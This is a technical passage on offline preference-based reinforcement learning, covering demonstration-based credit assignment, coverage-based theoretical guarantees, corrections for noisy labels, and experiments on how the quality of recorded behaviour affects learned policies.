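Demonstrations can supply good behaviour when it is rare in the preferred segments, but they can also help with credit assignment. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use them to decide which steps in a labelled segment should count most. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting, is a reward-first method. For each step, it finds the most similar state and action in an expert demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. It then computes

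$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\tau}},\qquad f(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

and fits the rewards with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. If two steps have distances of 0.1 and 0.5 and $\tau=0.2$, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the label changes the first reward about seven times as much as the second.

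These weights come from evidence other than the labels, unlike the Preference Transformer's. But the formula also applies to rejected segments, where it pushes the most expert-like step down the hardest. To correct this, similar steps have to appear in preferred segments in other comparisons. The weights are also relative, so they sum to 1 even in a segment where no step resembles the demonstration.

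Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight Meta-World tasks with one demonstration from a trained expert policy. They used implicit Q-learning for every reward-first method in the comparison. LiRE, the strongest baseline on average, learns from rankings of several segments. These are success rates in per cent with 200 labels:

| Task | Single-step network | LiRE | Search-Based Preference Weighting |
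|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Unplug | 28.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Box Close | 2.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 23.2 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
| Sweep Into | 24.8 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Handle Pull | 27.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial Turn | 44.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer Open | 94.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Lever Pull | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 42.5 | 56.1 | 68.7 |

With 100 labels, the averages were 45.2, 54.2 and 62.1. The advantage is large on Sweep and Box Close, but many of the standard deviations across the five training runs exceed 10 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The two baselines in the table also had no demonstration to learn from. Comparing the method with others that use demonstrations is a fairer test of how it uses the demonstration, and Gao and colleagues report that it beat imitation and other combinations of demonstrations and preferences in most cases.

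Safety requires a different kind of added feedback, because a comparison can't show that both segments are unacceptable. If a robot arm knocks over a glass in both clips, one clip is still labeled as preferred, and a positive-feedback term will train the policy to imitate it. PreSa addresses this by adding binary safety labels to the preferences. Each label applies to one segment, so even the preferred segment can be marked as unsafe.

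## What the proofs require of the data

Mathematical guarantees show when more data can make up for a low share of good behaviour. Each one bounds how far the learned policy's return can fall below that of some target policy. The guarantees below apply to methods that estimate rewards or advantages from the labels, nearly all of which are deliberately pessimistic. These guarantees do not cover CPL or losses with a positive-feedback term.

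### Measuring coverage

For a task of $H$ steps, the coverage coefficient compares how often a target policy $\pi$ does something with how often the recordings contain it:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the same probability for the recorded behaviour. If the target takes some action in 30% of its runs and the recordings contain it in 3%, the ratio is 10. If the recordings never contain something the target does, the coefficient is infinite.

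Uniform coverage requires a finite coefficient for every policy. The recordings of a delivery robot would then have to include it driving into walls and down stairs. Single-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient only for the target policy. Recordings of a careful operator have a coefficient of 1 for the operator's own policy, even though they never show the robot driving down stairs. A pessimistic algorithm can work under this weaker condition because it assigns low value to driving down stairs without learning how bad that would be.

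### Why comparisons need more coverage

Step-by-step coverage is enough to learn how the environment responds to actions. It may not be enough to learn from comparisons, because each label depends on the difference between the total rewards of two trajectories. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a task that has one state and two actions. In its shortest version, the agent acts twice, and either A or B is the action that earns 1 point each time the agent takes it.

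| Run | In the recordings? | Total if A earns the points | Total if B earns the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A, then A | No | 2 | 0 |
| B, then B | No | 0 | 2 |

If the two recorded runs are equally common, each action appears at each step half the time, so the step-by-step coefficient is only 2 for either of the best policies. But the recorded runs always tie, so the labels are coin flips whichever action earns the points, and no number of labels can show which one does. Any policy therefore loses at least 1 of the 2 possible points in one of the two cases. A single recording with a reward at each step would be enough to identify the action that earns the points.

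The recordings contain no run like the target's. A coefficient for whole runs, $C_{\text{tr}}=\max_\tau d^\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, measures this mismatch and is infinite in the example. It can be very large even when every run has some chance of appearing. If the target always takes action A for ten steps and the recorded policy takes it half the time, the step-by-step coefficient is 2 and the whole-run coefficient is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

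Zhan and colleagues also define a less demanding coefficient, which depends on the rewards that the learner considers possible. Write $\Delta_r$ for the difference in total reward between two runs under a candidate reward $r$, and $\Delta^*$ for the true difference. Then

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}[\Delta^*-\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded pairs}}[(\Delta^*-\Delta_r)^2]}}\right\}$$

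The numerator is the error in the target's estimated lead over a reference, usually the recorded behaviour, and the denominator is the typical error on pairs like the recorded ones. If the typical error is 0.1 and $C_r$ is 3, the estimate of the target's lead is too low by at most 0.3. With the recorded behaviour as the reference, $C_r$ is never more than $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$. It can be much smaller when the candidate rewards are simple, because a reward with few parameters that fits the recorded runs can also fit unrecorded ones.

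### What the learned policy can compete with

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND, first fits a reward to the labels by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best one. Finally, it chooses the policy whose lead over the reference is largest under the least favourable of these rewards:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[r(\tau)]\big)$$

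Suppose the surviving rewards put one policy between 2 and 3 points ahead of the reference, and another between 1 point behind and 6 ahead. FREEHAND chooses the first because its worst case is better, even if the second scores higher under the best-fitting reward. This is the same kind of pessimism that justified the supervised term in the previous section. The calculation needs a reference because the labels determine differences in reward but not its overall level.

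With $N$ labelled pairs, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct reward functions the learner considers, and $\kappa$ depends on how labels arise. The proof shows that the true reward almost certainly survives the second step, and that every surviving reward predicts the differences between recorded runs well. The coefficient $C_r$ carries this accuracy over to the target. Because FREEHAND maximises the worst case, its policy can trail the target only by as much as the worst case underestimates the target.

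The algorithm does not use the target policy, so the bound holds for every policy that the data cover. The best possible policy may not be among them. If the target is the reference, $C_r$ is zero, so the learned policy should be at least as good as the recorded behaviour, apart from a small error from estimating the reference's average reward from a sample.

This version assumes the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. In a second version, the learner estimates these responses from the recordings, which adds an error term that depends on how well the recordings cover the transitions at each step. Choosing the policy is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues only sketch a practical approximation.

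### How realistic the assumptions are

The guarantee requires the true reward to be among the candidate reward functions, an assumption called realisability. This assumption fails for the Hopper backflip if the network scores each step separately, because the true reward depends on earlier steps. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, which would cover the backflip, but a larger set of candidates raises $\log\mathcal{N}$ and therefore the number of labels needed.

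The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, or another known formula that depends only on the difference in total reward. $\kappa$ is the inverse of the formula's smallest slope. Under Bradley-Terry, $\kappa$ is about 5.1 if total rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. Since the number of pairs in the bound grows with $\kappa^2$, the wider range requires about 870 times as many pairs for the same loss in points. When one run is far better than another, the label is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap.

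This guarantee can still hold when the labels reflect regret. Averaged over a policy's runs, the total optimal advantage equals the policy's return minus the best possible return, so one can treat the advantage as the reward in the theorem without changing the loss relative to the target. But the candidate reward functions must then include the advantage function, which can be more complicated than the original reward. Labels that reflect neither return nor regret lead the algorithm towards the wrong objective.

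The proof also assumes the pairs are independent. The dense Meta-World set has about 3.1 million comparisons, but they all come from 2,500 segments, which make only 1,250 pairs if each segment appears once. Using 3.1 million as $N$ in the formula would make the guarantee look far stronger than it is.

Coverage requirements are milder if people compare single actions in the same state and judge them by their optimal long-term value. Zhan and colleagues show that the recordings then need to cover the states that the best policy visits, while the compared pairs need to cover its actions and the alternatives. Their proof assumes that near-ties between the best action and others are rare, and that the labeller can foresee the consequences of an action. CPL has the same difficulty with foresight.

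### What one label per run costs

Whole-run coverage is not always necessary. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee that uses the step-by-step coefficient $C$. They start with runs that each have a single numerical score, whose average is the run's true total reward, and assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With $n$ runs, the loss relative to the best policy is at most of order

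$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving this loss requires four times as many runs, and doubling the length of the task requires 16 times as many for the same loss in points.

The OPAC algorithm repeatedly searches for rewards and values that fit the data but give the current policy the smallest advantage over the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions that score higher under those values. The value network must be able to represent the values that arise under every candidate reward, a demanding condition called completeness.

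The $H^2$ is unavoidable with one score per run. Ren and Xie construct a task with one state per step, two actions, deterministic transitions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2, and prove that every algorithm can lose on the order of $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ on some version of it. The number of runs needed therefore grows as $H^4$, compared with an earlier lower bound of $H^3$ for data with a reward at every step. Since the task has good coverage and nothing to learn about transitions, the extra factor comes from compressing the rewards into one number.

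This does not contradict the example with actions A and B, because Ren and Xie assume that one policy produced all the recordings and chose each action from the current state and step alone. A policy that picked A or B at random each time would sometimes produce A twice in a row or B twice in a row. The example has no such recordings, so the second action must depend on the first. Pooled data from several controllers can have the same problem, because a controller's early actions help predict its later ones.

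For preferences, Ren and Xie keep the term $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ but multiply it by a factor that depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If $\gamma$ is the number that multiplies the difference in total reward, the factor is $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$, with

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma H}}{(1+e^{\gamma H})^2}$$

With $\gamma=1$, the factor is about 210 for a 10-step task and 31,000 for a 20-step task. A smaller $\gamma$ avoids this exponential growth but makes the labels noisier, and even with the best $\gamma$ for each task length, the factor is still about $2.1H$. With this factor included, the bound for preferences grows at least as fast as $H^3$. The bound may be loose, because the matching lower bound covers only numerical scores.

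A different kind of objective can make learning practically impossible. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right action out of two, and a run succeeds only if every action is right. Random recordings have a step-by-step coefficient of 2, but only about one run in a million succeeds. For tasks of this kind with $H$ steps, Ren and Xie prove that a learner with $n$ runs, each marked as a success or a failure, can fall short of the best policy by at least $\frac14(1-n\,2^{1-H})$. With 100,000 runs of 20 steps, that is a shortfall of about 0.20 in the probability of success. Comparing two failed runs by whether they succeeded would add no information. A person who can see that one of them came closer to success provides information that these labels lack.

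### When more data can replace better data

These bounds lead to a simple rule for the high-quality share. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the recorded runs comes from the target policy, and the rest come from anywhere else. The probability of any run in the recordings is then at least $q$ times its probability under the target:

$$\mu(\tau)=q\,d^{\pi}(\tau)+(1-q)\,\nu(\tau)\ \ge\ q\,d^{\pi}(\tau)$$

The whole-run and step-by-step coefficients are therefore both at most $1/q$. In the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{qN}$, so doubling $N$ can offset halving $q$. For example, 2,000 pairs with a high-quality share of 50% give the same leading term as 4,000 pairs with a share of 25%, because $qN$ is 1,000 in both cases. With a share of 1%, the same term would require 100,000 pairs.

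Ren and Xie's bound also contains the ratio $C/n$, so it has the same trade-off between $C$ and $n$. However, a mixture of a good controller and a bad one usually violates their assumption of a single behaviour policy, so the argument applies more directly to Zhan and colleagues' theorem.

The extra data must include extra labels, because $N$ in the bound is the number of labelled pairs. Adding unlabelled runs improves only the estimate of the transitions. This matters because preference datasets are usually much smaller than behaviour datasets.

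More data also cannot remove errors that come from the networks. If the value network cannot represent the required values exactly, the bound of Ren and Xie contains a further term of order $\sqrt{HC\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the approximation error. This term does not shrink as $n$ grows. Ignoring constants, it is 0.14 when $C=2$ and 0.45 when $C=20$, for $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. If $C$ is as large as $1/q$, reducing the high-quality share from 50% to 5% makes the term about three times as large.

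How well more data can make up for poor data also depends on the algorithm. FREEHAND uses poor runs as evidence about what to avoid, so they do little harm. Behaviour cloning on preferred segments copies any poor segments that won their comparisons, and doubling the number of pairs doesn't change the share of poor segments it copies.

$1/q$ is only an upper limit on the coefficient, so a small share of high-quality data does not prove that coverage is poor, as the random cart-and-pole recordings of Shin and colleagues showed. Some offline algorithms also perform well with wrong rewards, which none of these bounds explains.

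### Separating transition error from preference error

Recordings and labels can be the bottleneck at different times. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Sim-OPRL, that treats them separately. It first fits a model of the environment to the recordings. It then finds several policies, each the best under some reward that fits the labels so far, and simulates runs from the two whose comparison is most uncertain. A person compares the simulated runs, and the method updates the reward. It uses optimistic estimates of uncertain rewards, to choose informative comparisons, but pessimistic estimates of uncertain transitions.

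Leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses when people compare recorded runs and when they compare simulated runs are at most

$$\text{recorded: }\ \frac{HR_{\max}C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{\alpha\kappa C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}\qquad\qquad \text{simulated: }\ \frac{HR_{\max}C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

Here $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, $N_p$ is the number of labelled pairs and $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. The coefficients $C_T$ and $C_R$ measure coverage for transitions and rewards. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for randomly chosen pairs and can be smaller if the method selects the most uncertain pairs. Simulation removes $C_R$ because the method can create runs that resemble the policies it needs to compare, but $C_T$ remains because the simulator must be learned from the recordings.

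If transition error alone causes a loss of $\varepsilon_T$ and the aim is a total loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of labels needed grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, a 15-point loss from transition error requires four times as many labels as a 10-point loss. As the loss from transition error approaches 20 points, the number of labels needed grows without limit.

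Pace and colleagues measured how many comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are averages over six experiments:

| Task | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
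| Sepsis treatment simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On every task, Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels than the method that compared recorded runs. The last column shows the advantage of practising in the real environment, which is largest in the sepsis simulator. In the star problem, Pace and colleagues found that smaller sets of recordings and less optimal behaviour required more labels, as the theory predicts. Fully optimal recordings were an exception, because they contained too little variety to learn a reward from comparisons.

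Sim-OPRL never acts in the environment during training, but it chooses new comparisons, so someone with a fixed preference set cannot use that part of the method. Its simulated runs must also be realistic enough for a person to judge.

### Correcting for wrong labels

All these guarantees assume that labels contain only the randomness in the preference model. Suppose that someone also flips each label at random with a known probability $e$. If $p$ is the original probability of preferring the first run, the observed probability is

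$$\tilde p=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\tilde p-e}{1-2e}$$

For a lead of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is 0.731. If 20% of labels are flipped, the observed probability is 0.639, and the formula recovers 0.731. Without the formula, a learner would estimate a lead of 1 as 0.57 and a lead of 3 as only 1.22, so random flips compress large differences more than small ones. This can change which policy looks best when outcomes are uncertain.

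The same correction works on the training loss. If $\ell(y)$ is the loss for the observed label and $\ell(\bar y)$ the loss for the opposite label, one trains on

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y)-e\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2e}$$

This equals the loss on the original label when averaged over the random flips. But dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies the sampling error, so for evenly matched runs the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the observed probability is always 0.5, the denominator is zero, and the labels contain no information. Above 50%, one can reverse all the labels and apply the same correction.

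The theorem of Zhan and colleagues can also account for the flips, since it allows any known increasing formula for the labels. Flips multiply the formula's slope by $1-2e$, so $\kappa$ rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$ and the number of pairs in the bound again rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. A dataset with a high-quality share of 25% and 20% flips would therefore need about 5.6 times as many pairs as one with a share of 50% and no flips.

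The learner has to assume the correct flip rate. If the true rate is 20% and the learner assumes 10%, it estimates a true lead of 1 as 0.72. If it assumes 30%, a true lead of 3 produces a corrected probability of 1.18, which is impossible.

People rarely make mistakes at one fixed rate, because close comparisons are harder. The multiplier $\gamma$ describes this better than a fixed error rate does. At $\gamma=0$ a rater guesses, and as $\gamma$ grows the rater picks the better run more reliably, especially when the gap between the runs is large. With one rater, a wrong $\gamma$ only rescales the estimated rewards and leaves the best policy unchanged. With several raters of different ability, ignoring the differences gives careless answers too much influence. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* models rater competence, but its method goes on to explore online, so its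 guarantee does not apply to a policy trained only on fixed records.

Mistakes that target particular comparisons do much more harm than random ones. Suppose that 5% of runs are good, the pairs are random and every label is correct. Only 9.5% of pairs then contain exactly one good run. Reversing half of those labels, or 4.75% of the whole set, makes good and bad runs win equally often against each other, so the learner cannot tell which are better, however many labels it has. If the same number of labels were flipped at random, the good run would still win about 95% of these comparisons. In general, if a share $q$ of runs is good, hiding the difference takes reversing a share $q(1-q)$ of the labels, which is 25% when half the runs are good. Any guarantee against targeted corruption must therefore limit the corrupted share according to how well the labelled pairs cover good behaviour.

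## Experiments that vary the recorded behaviour

The proofs limit how much performance a policy can lose when the recordings contain little good behaviour. Experiments can measure the actual drop, but they need a control in which the reward contains no information about the task, because some recordings produce good policies even without an informative reward.

### Taking the reward away

The constant-reward test of Shin and colleagues is such a control, and it covered 17 datasets in all. Besides setting every reward to the dataset's average, they tried setting every reward to zero, and they measured a policy that acts at random. These are some of the returns, averaged over three training runs:

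| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

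True rewards made no clear difference on Hopper medium-replay. In the small maze, they raised the score by about 50 points, and the policy trained without them did little better than random actions. In the traffic task, the policy trained without true rewards did worse than random actions.

A positive constant reward still favours staying upright in Hopper, because a fall ends the run. Using the average reward as the constant gave better results than using zero on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length, neither was consistently better. Zero is therefore the better control for tasks that end with a fall.

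The control also shows which datasets can distinguish good reward-learning methods from bad ones. Shin and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which pairs to label, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where a policy trained with the true rewards gets 100 and random actions get 0. On HalfCheetah medium, all five scored between 94 and 103. In the larger maze, where rewards matter, they ranged from 44 to 86.

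These results show only where advantage-weighted regression makes little use of rewards. It failed on the HalfCheetah expert data even with true rewards, so less accurate rewards could do little further harm there. Other algorithms may use rewards better. On Hopper medium-replay, for example, the policies of Xu and colleagues did far worse with a poorly fitted reward than with the true one.

### Why a wrong reward can still work

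An offline algorithm sometimes succeeds even when the reward has the wrong sign. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to pessimism. A pessimistic algorithm gives low value to anything the recordings don't support, so it favours policies that can continue for a long time without leaving the recorded states and actions. This tendency, the survival instinct of the title, helps if most policies that stay within the recordings also do the task well.

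Suppose someone has reversed the rewards, so that every recorded step earns −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that stays within the recordings forever gets −10 in total. Another policy leaves them after three steps, and the algorithm then applies a penalty of 20. That policy gets −2.71 for the three steps and −14.58 for the discounted penalty, or about −17.3 in total. The first policy therefore scores higher, even though every step it takes earns a negative reward.

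In Hopper, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy has to keep the robot upright to stay within the recorded data. A robot that stays upright for longer usually also hops further. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that mark a fall as the end of the task. Otherwise, the algorithm could have learned that falling stops negative rewards.

Their theorem requires the recordings to cover what the best policy does, and the algorithm to be pessimistic enough about leaving the recordings at any later time. It also requires what they call positive data bias. Let $\Pi(\tilde r)$ contain the policies that stay within the recordings and get close to the highest possible return there under a wrong reward $\tilde r$. The bias is strong if even the worst of these policies does well under the true reward:

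$$\max_{\tilde r}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\ \big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where the first maximum covers all the wrong rewards under consideration, $J$ uses the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is small. Recordings of an optimal policy satisfy this condition because following that policy is the only way to stay within them. Recordings of poor policies can satisfy it too, if bad runs end early. In a grid world where runs stop when the agent touches lava but can continue indefinitely once it reaches a key, a pessimistic algorithm found the key with zero, random and reversed rewards. Behaviour cloning failed on the same data, since it copies recorded actions without considering where they lead.

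To test this on a large scale, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and the Decision Transformer. The other two, ATAC and PSPI, come with proofs of pessimism. On the D4RL locomotion data, the results depended on whether longer runs were also better runs:

| Recordings | Are longer runs better? | Result with wrong rewards |
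|---|---|---|
| Hopper random and medium, Walker2D medium | Yes, strongly | ATAC and PSPI generally do well, sometimes better than with true rewards |
| Hopper and Walker2D medium-replay | Less so | Generally worse than with true rewards |
| HalfCheetah, except expert | No, all runs have 1,000 steps | In most cases no better than cloning |
| Walker2D and HalfCheetah expert | Not obviously, but the behaviour is near-optimal | Expert-level scores with all five algorithms |

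The two studies disagree on Hopper medium-replay, where Shin and colleagues saw no loss with constant rewards. A likely explanation is that their policy had gained little from the true rewards, since it earned only about 1,000 points with them. Li and colleagues attribute their result to the variety of the dataset. Many policies produced it, so it contains many ways to stay upright, and the reward is needed to distinguish the good ones from the bad ones.

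A similar bias appeared in 15 Meta-World tasks. Each dataset had 10 runs from a scripted policy and 100 runs from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. Failed runs timed out after 500 steps, while successful runs ended with a signal that made the algorithm treat them as continuing indefinitely. When trained with wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat behaviour cloning, and they clearly beat it at inserting a peg, pushing and reaching.

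Rewards still matter in some D4RL experiments. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the Walker2D sets. In later tests by Pang and colleagues, a better reward model greatly improved TD3+BC's locomotion scores on the same recordings. The bias can also work against the user, because even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the recordings mostly contain ways of surviving that the user dislikes.

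Li and colleagues recommend training with zero, random and reversed rewards and comparing the worst resulting return with an estimate of the best possible return $\hat J^*$:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}})}$$

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the estimate is 5. If that policy earns 100 or more, the estimate is infinite. For a reward-first method, this would show how much of its score it could get without any labels. A direct method has no reward to replace, but one could shuffle its labels instead.

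### When random recordings are enough

Varied recordings make the reward more important and widen the range of behaviours that can be taught with preference labels. Shin and colleagues could teach their robot to orbit because its recorded trips included short stretches in many directions, which the offline algorithm could join into a circuit. From the same recordings, they also taught it to trace a "2" and a "Z" and to stay near the top of the maze. In another maze, it learned from 25 actively chosen comparisons to take a longer route around a forbidden region. They show these results as plotted paths, without scores, so it is hard to tell how reliable the behaviours were.

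The cart-and-pole test is easier to measure. Its random runs contained almost equal amounts of clockwise and counter-clockwise spinning, but training raised clockwise spinning only from 71 to 128 steps out of 200, while counter-clockwise spinning reached 190. The number of useful steps in the recordings therefore can't explain the difference, which could come from the labels, the learned reward or the policy training.

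Random recordings can fail even when the dataset is large. The random HalfCheetah dataset contains a million steps, five times as many as the cart-and-pole data, yet advantage-weighted regression with true rewards earned a return of only 11.0, or about 2.4 on D4RL's normalised scale. Preference labels did no better in practical terms. The best way of choosing pairs scored 113.7 relative to the true rewards, but this is only about 2.7 on the D4RL scale. Since the policy did just as badly with correct rewards at every step, the recordings or the offline algorithm must be the cause.

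A likely explanation is that running requires longer stretches of useful movement than controlling the pole does. A random push can briefly move the pole in the right direction, and the algorithm can combine many such pushes. Running requires several joints to coordinate for a whole stride, which random actions rarely produce. The algorithm cannot combine strides that are missing from the data, and labels that rank one clumsy movement above another provide little information about how to run.

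Random recordings can also differ too little to compare. In a long task that allows no mistakes, like the one Ren and Xie analyse, nearly every random run fails, so comparing runs by success would almost always produce a tie. Pace and colleagues found that fully optimal runs can be too alike to compare. Useful recordings therefore need differences that the labeller can recognise, as well as pieces that the algorithm can combine.

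Which recorded behaviour is useful depends on the task. In *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) note that speed is good in a running task and bad in a yoga task. Their method, CAMP, uses recordings from several tasks. It ranks any run from the target task above any run from another task, and ranks runs from the same task by return. This adds clear comparisons even if the runs from the target task are all alike. However, these comparisons teach the model to recognise the task, and it still needs differences between runs of the target task to learn to perform it well.

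The high-quality share is therefore meaningful only for a particular goal. The random cart-and-pole runs contain no deliberate demonstrations of any of the three tasks, so counting only such demonstrations would give a share of zero. Counting individual steps instead would give about 12% for balancing and 36% for each direction of spinning.

### Better recordings at a fixed size

One way to vary the share is to replace some weaker runs with better ones and keep the total the same. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, did this with 50 trajectories per task. Their "novice" data came from five policies saved during training when they had reached 20% of final performance. The "mixture" data came from these five and another five that had reached 50%, with every policy supplying the same number of runs. (An appendix gives 20% for the second group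 too, but the higher scores of the mixture runs fit the figure of 50%.)

Their method, PbAIL, learns partly online. The preference set is fixed, but the policy practises in the simulator for a million steps. PbAIL fits a reward to the labels and also adds virtual preferences, which assume that a recorded step is better than a step by the current policy. This is a kind of positive feedback for the recordings, and it becomes misleading once the policy surpasses them. PbAIL therefore learns a probability $\alpha$ that each virtual preference is correct:

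$$P(x\succ x')=\alpha\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma\big(r(x')-r(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a recorded step, $x'$ is a step by the policy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The table compares PbAIL with CAIL, an imitation method that uses preferences to weight the recordings. Both had 1,225 scripted labels, one for every pair of 50 clips. A score of 0 is the performance of random actions, and 1 is the final performance of a policy trained on true rewards.

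| Task | Recordings, novice | Recordings, mixture | CAIL, novice | CAIL, mixture | PbAIL, novice | PbAIL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Walker2D | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
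| Pusher | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Better recordings didn't help PbAIL, whose average score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation methods benefit more. CAIL improved on Ant, Walker2D and Hopper but got worse on Pusher and Swimmer, and its average stayed at about 0.5. The test is also mild, since the recordings' average score rose only from 0.31 to 0.42 and hardly changed on the humanoid task.

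In an ablation on the novice data, when PbAIL trusted every virtual preference, its policies scored about the same as the recordings on most tasks, with 0.30 on Ant and 0.31 on Hopper. Estimating which virtual preferences to trust raised these scores to 0.72 and 1.13. Treating all recorded behaviour as good therefore kept the policy near the level of the recordings, even though the policy could practise.

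Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, tested a wider range of quality. Their method, PAIL, also learns partly online, and it asks for new labels during training. It fits a reward to scripted preferences and then imitates each demonstration $\tau$ in proportion to

$$\rho(\tau)\propto e^{\hat R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the demonstration's total learned reward and $\beta$ controls how selective the weighting is. With $\beta=7$, demonstrations with totals of 50, 35 and 20 get weights of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.01. The method also adds high-scoring runs from its own practice to the demonstrations.

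They used 10 demonstrations of low, medium or high quality for each of five locomotion tasks, and 60 preference labels. These are averages over the five tasks, on a scale similar to that of the previous table:

| Quality | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Imitation without preferences | Preferences after a cloned start | PAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
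| Medium | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

Poor demonstrations hurt PAIL much less than one might expect. The average demonstration was 0.44 points worse in the low-quality set than in the high-quality set, but PAIL's score was only 0.19 points lower. The loss was larger on Walker2D, where PAIL scored 0.48 with low-quality demonstrations and 0.88 with medium ones. Increasing the number of labels to 1,400 raised PAIL's average score with low-quality demonstrations only from 0.75 to 0.78, so a shortage of labels was not the main problem.

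A policy that collects no runs of its own during training can't be expected to show the same resilience. In an ablation on Walker2D, reweighting the demonstrations brought the policy close to the best of the original ones, but it surpassed them only when PAIL could add successful runs that the policy had collected itself.

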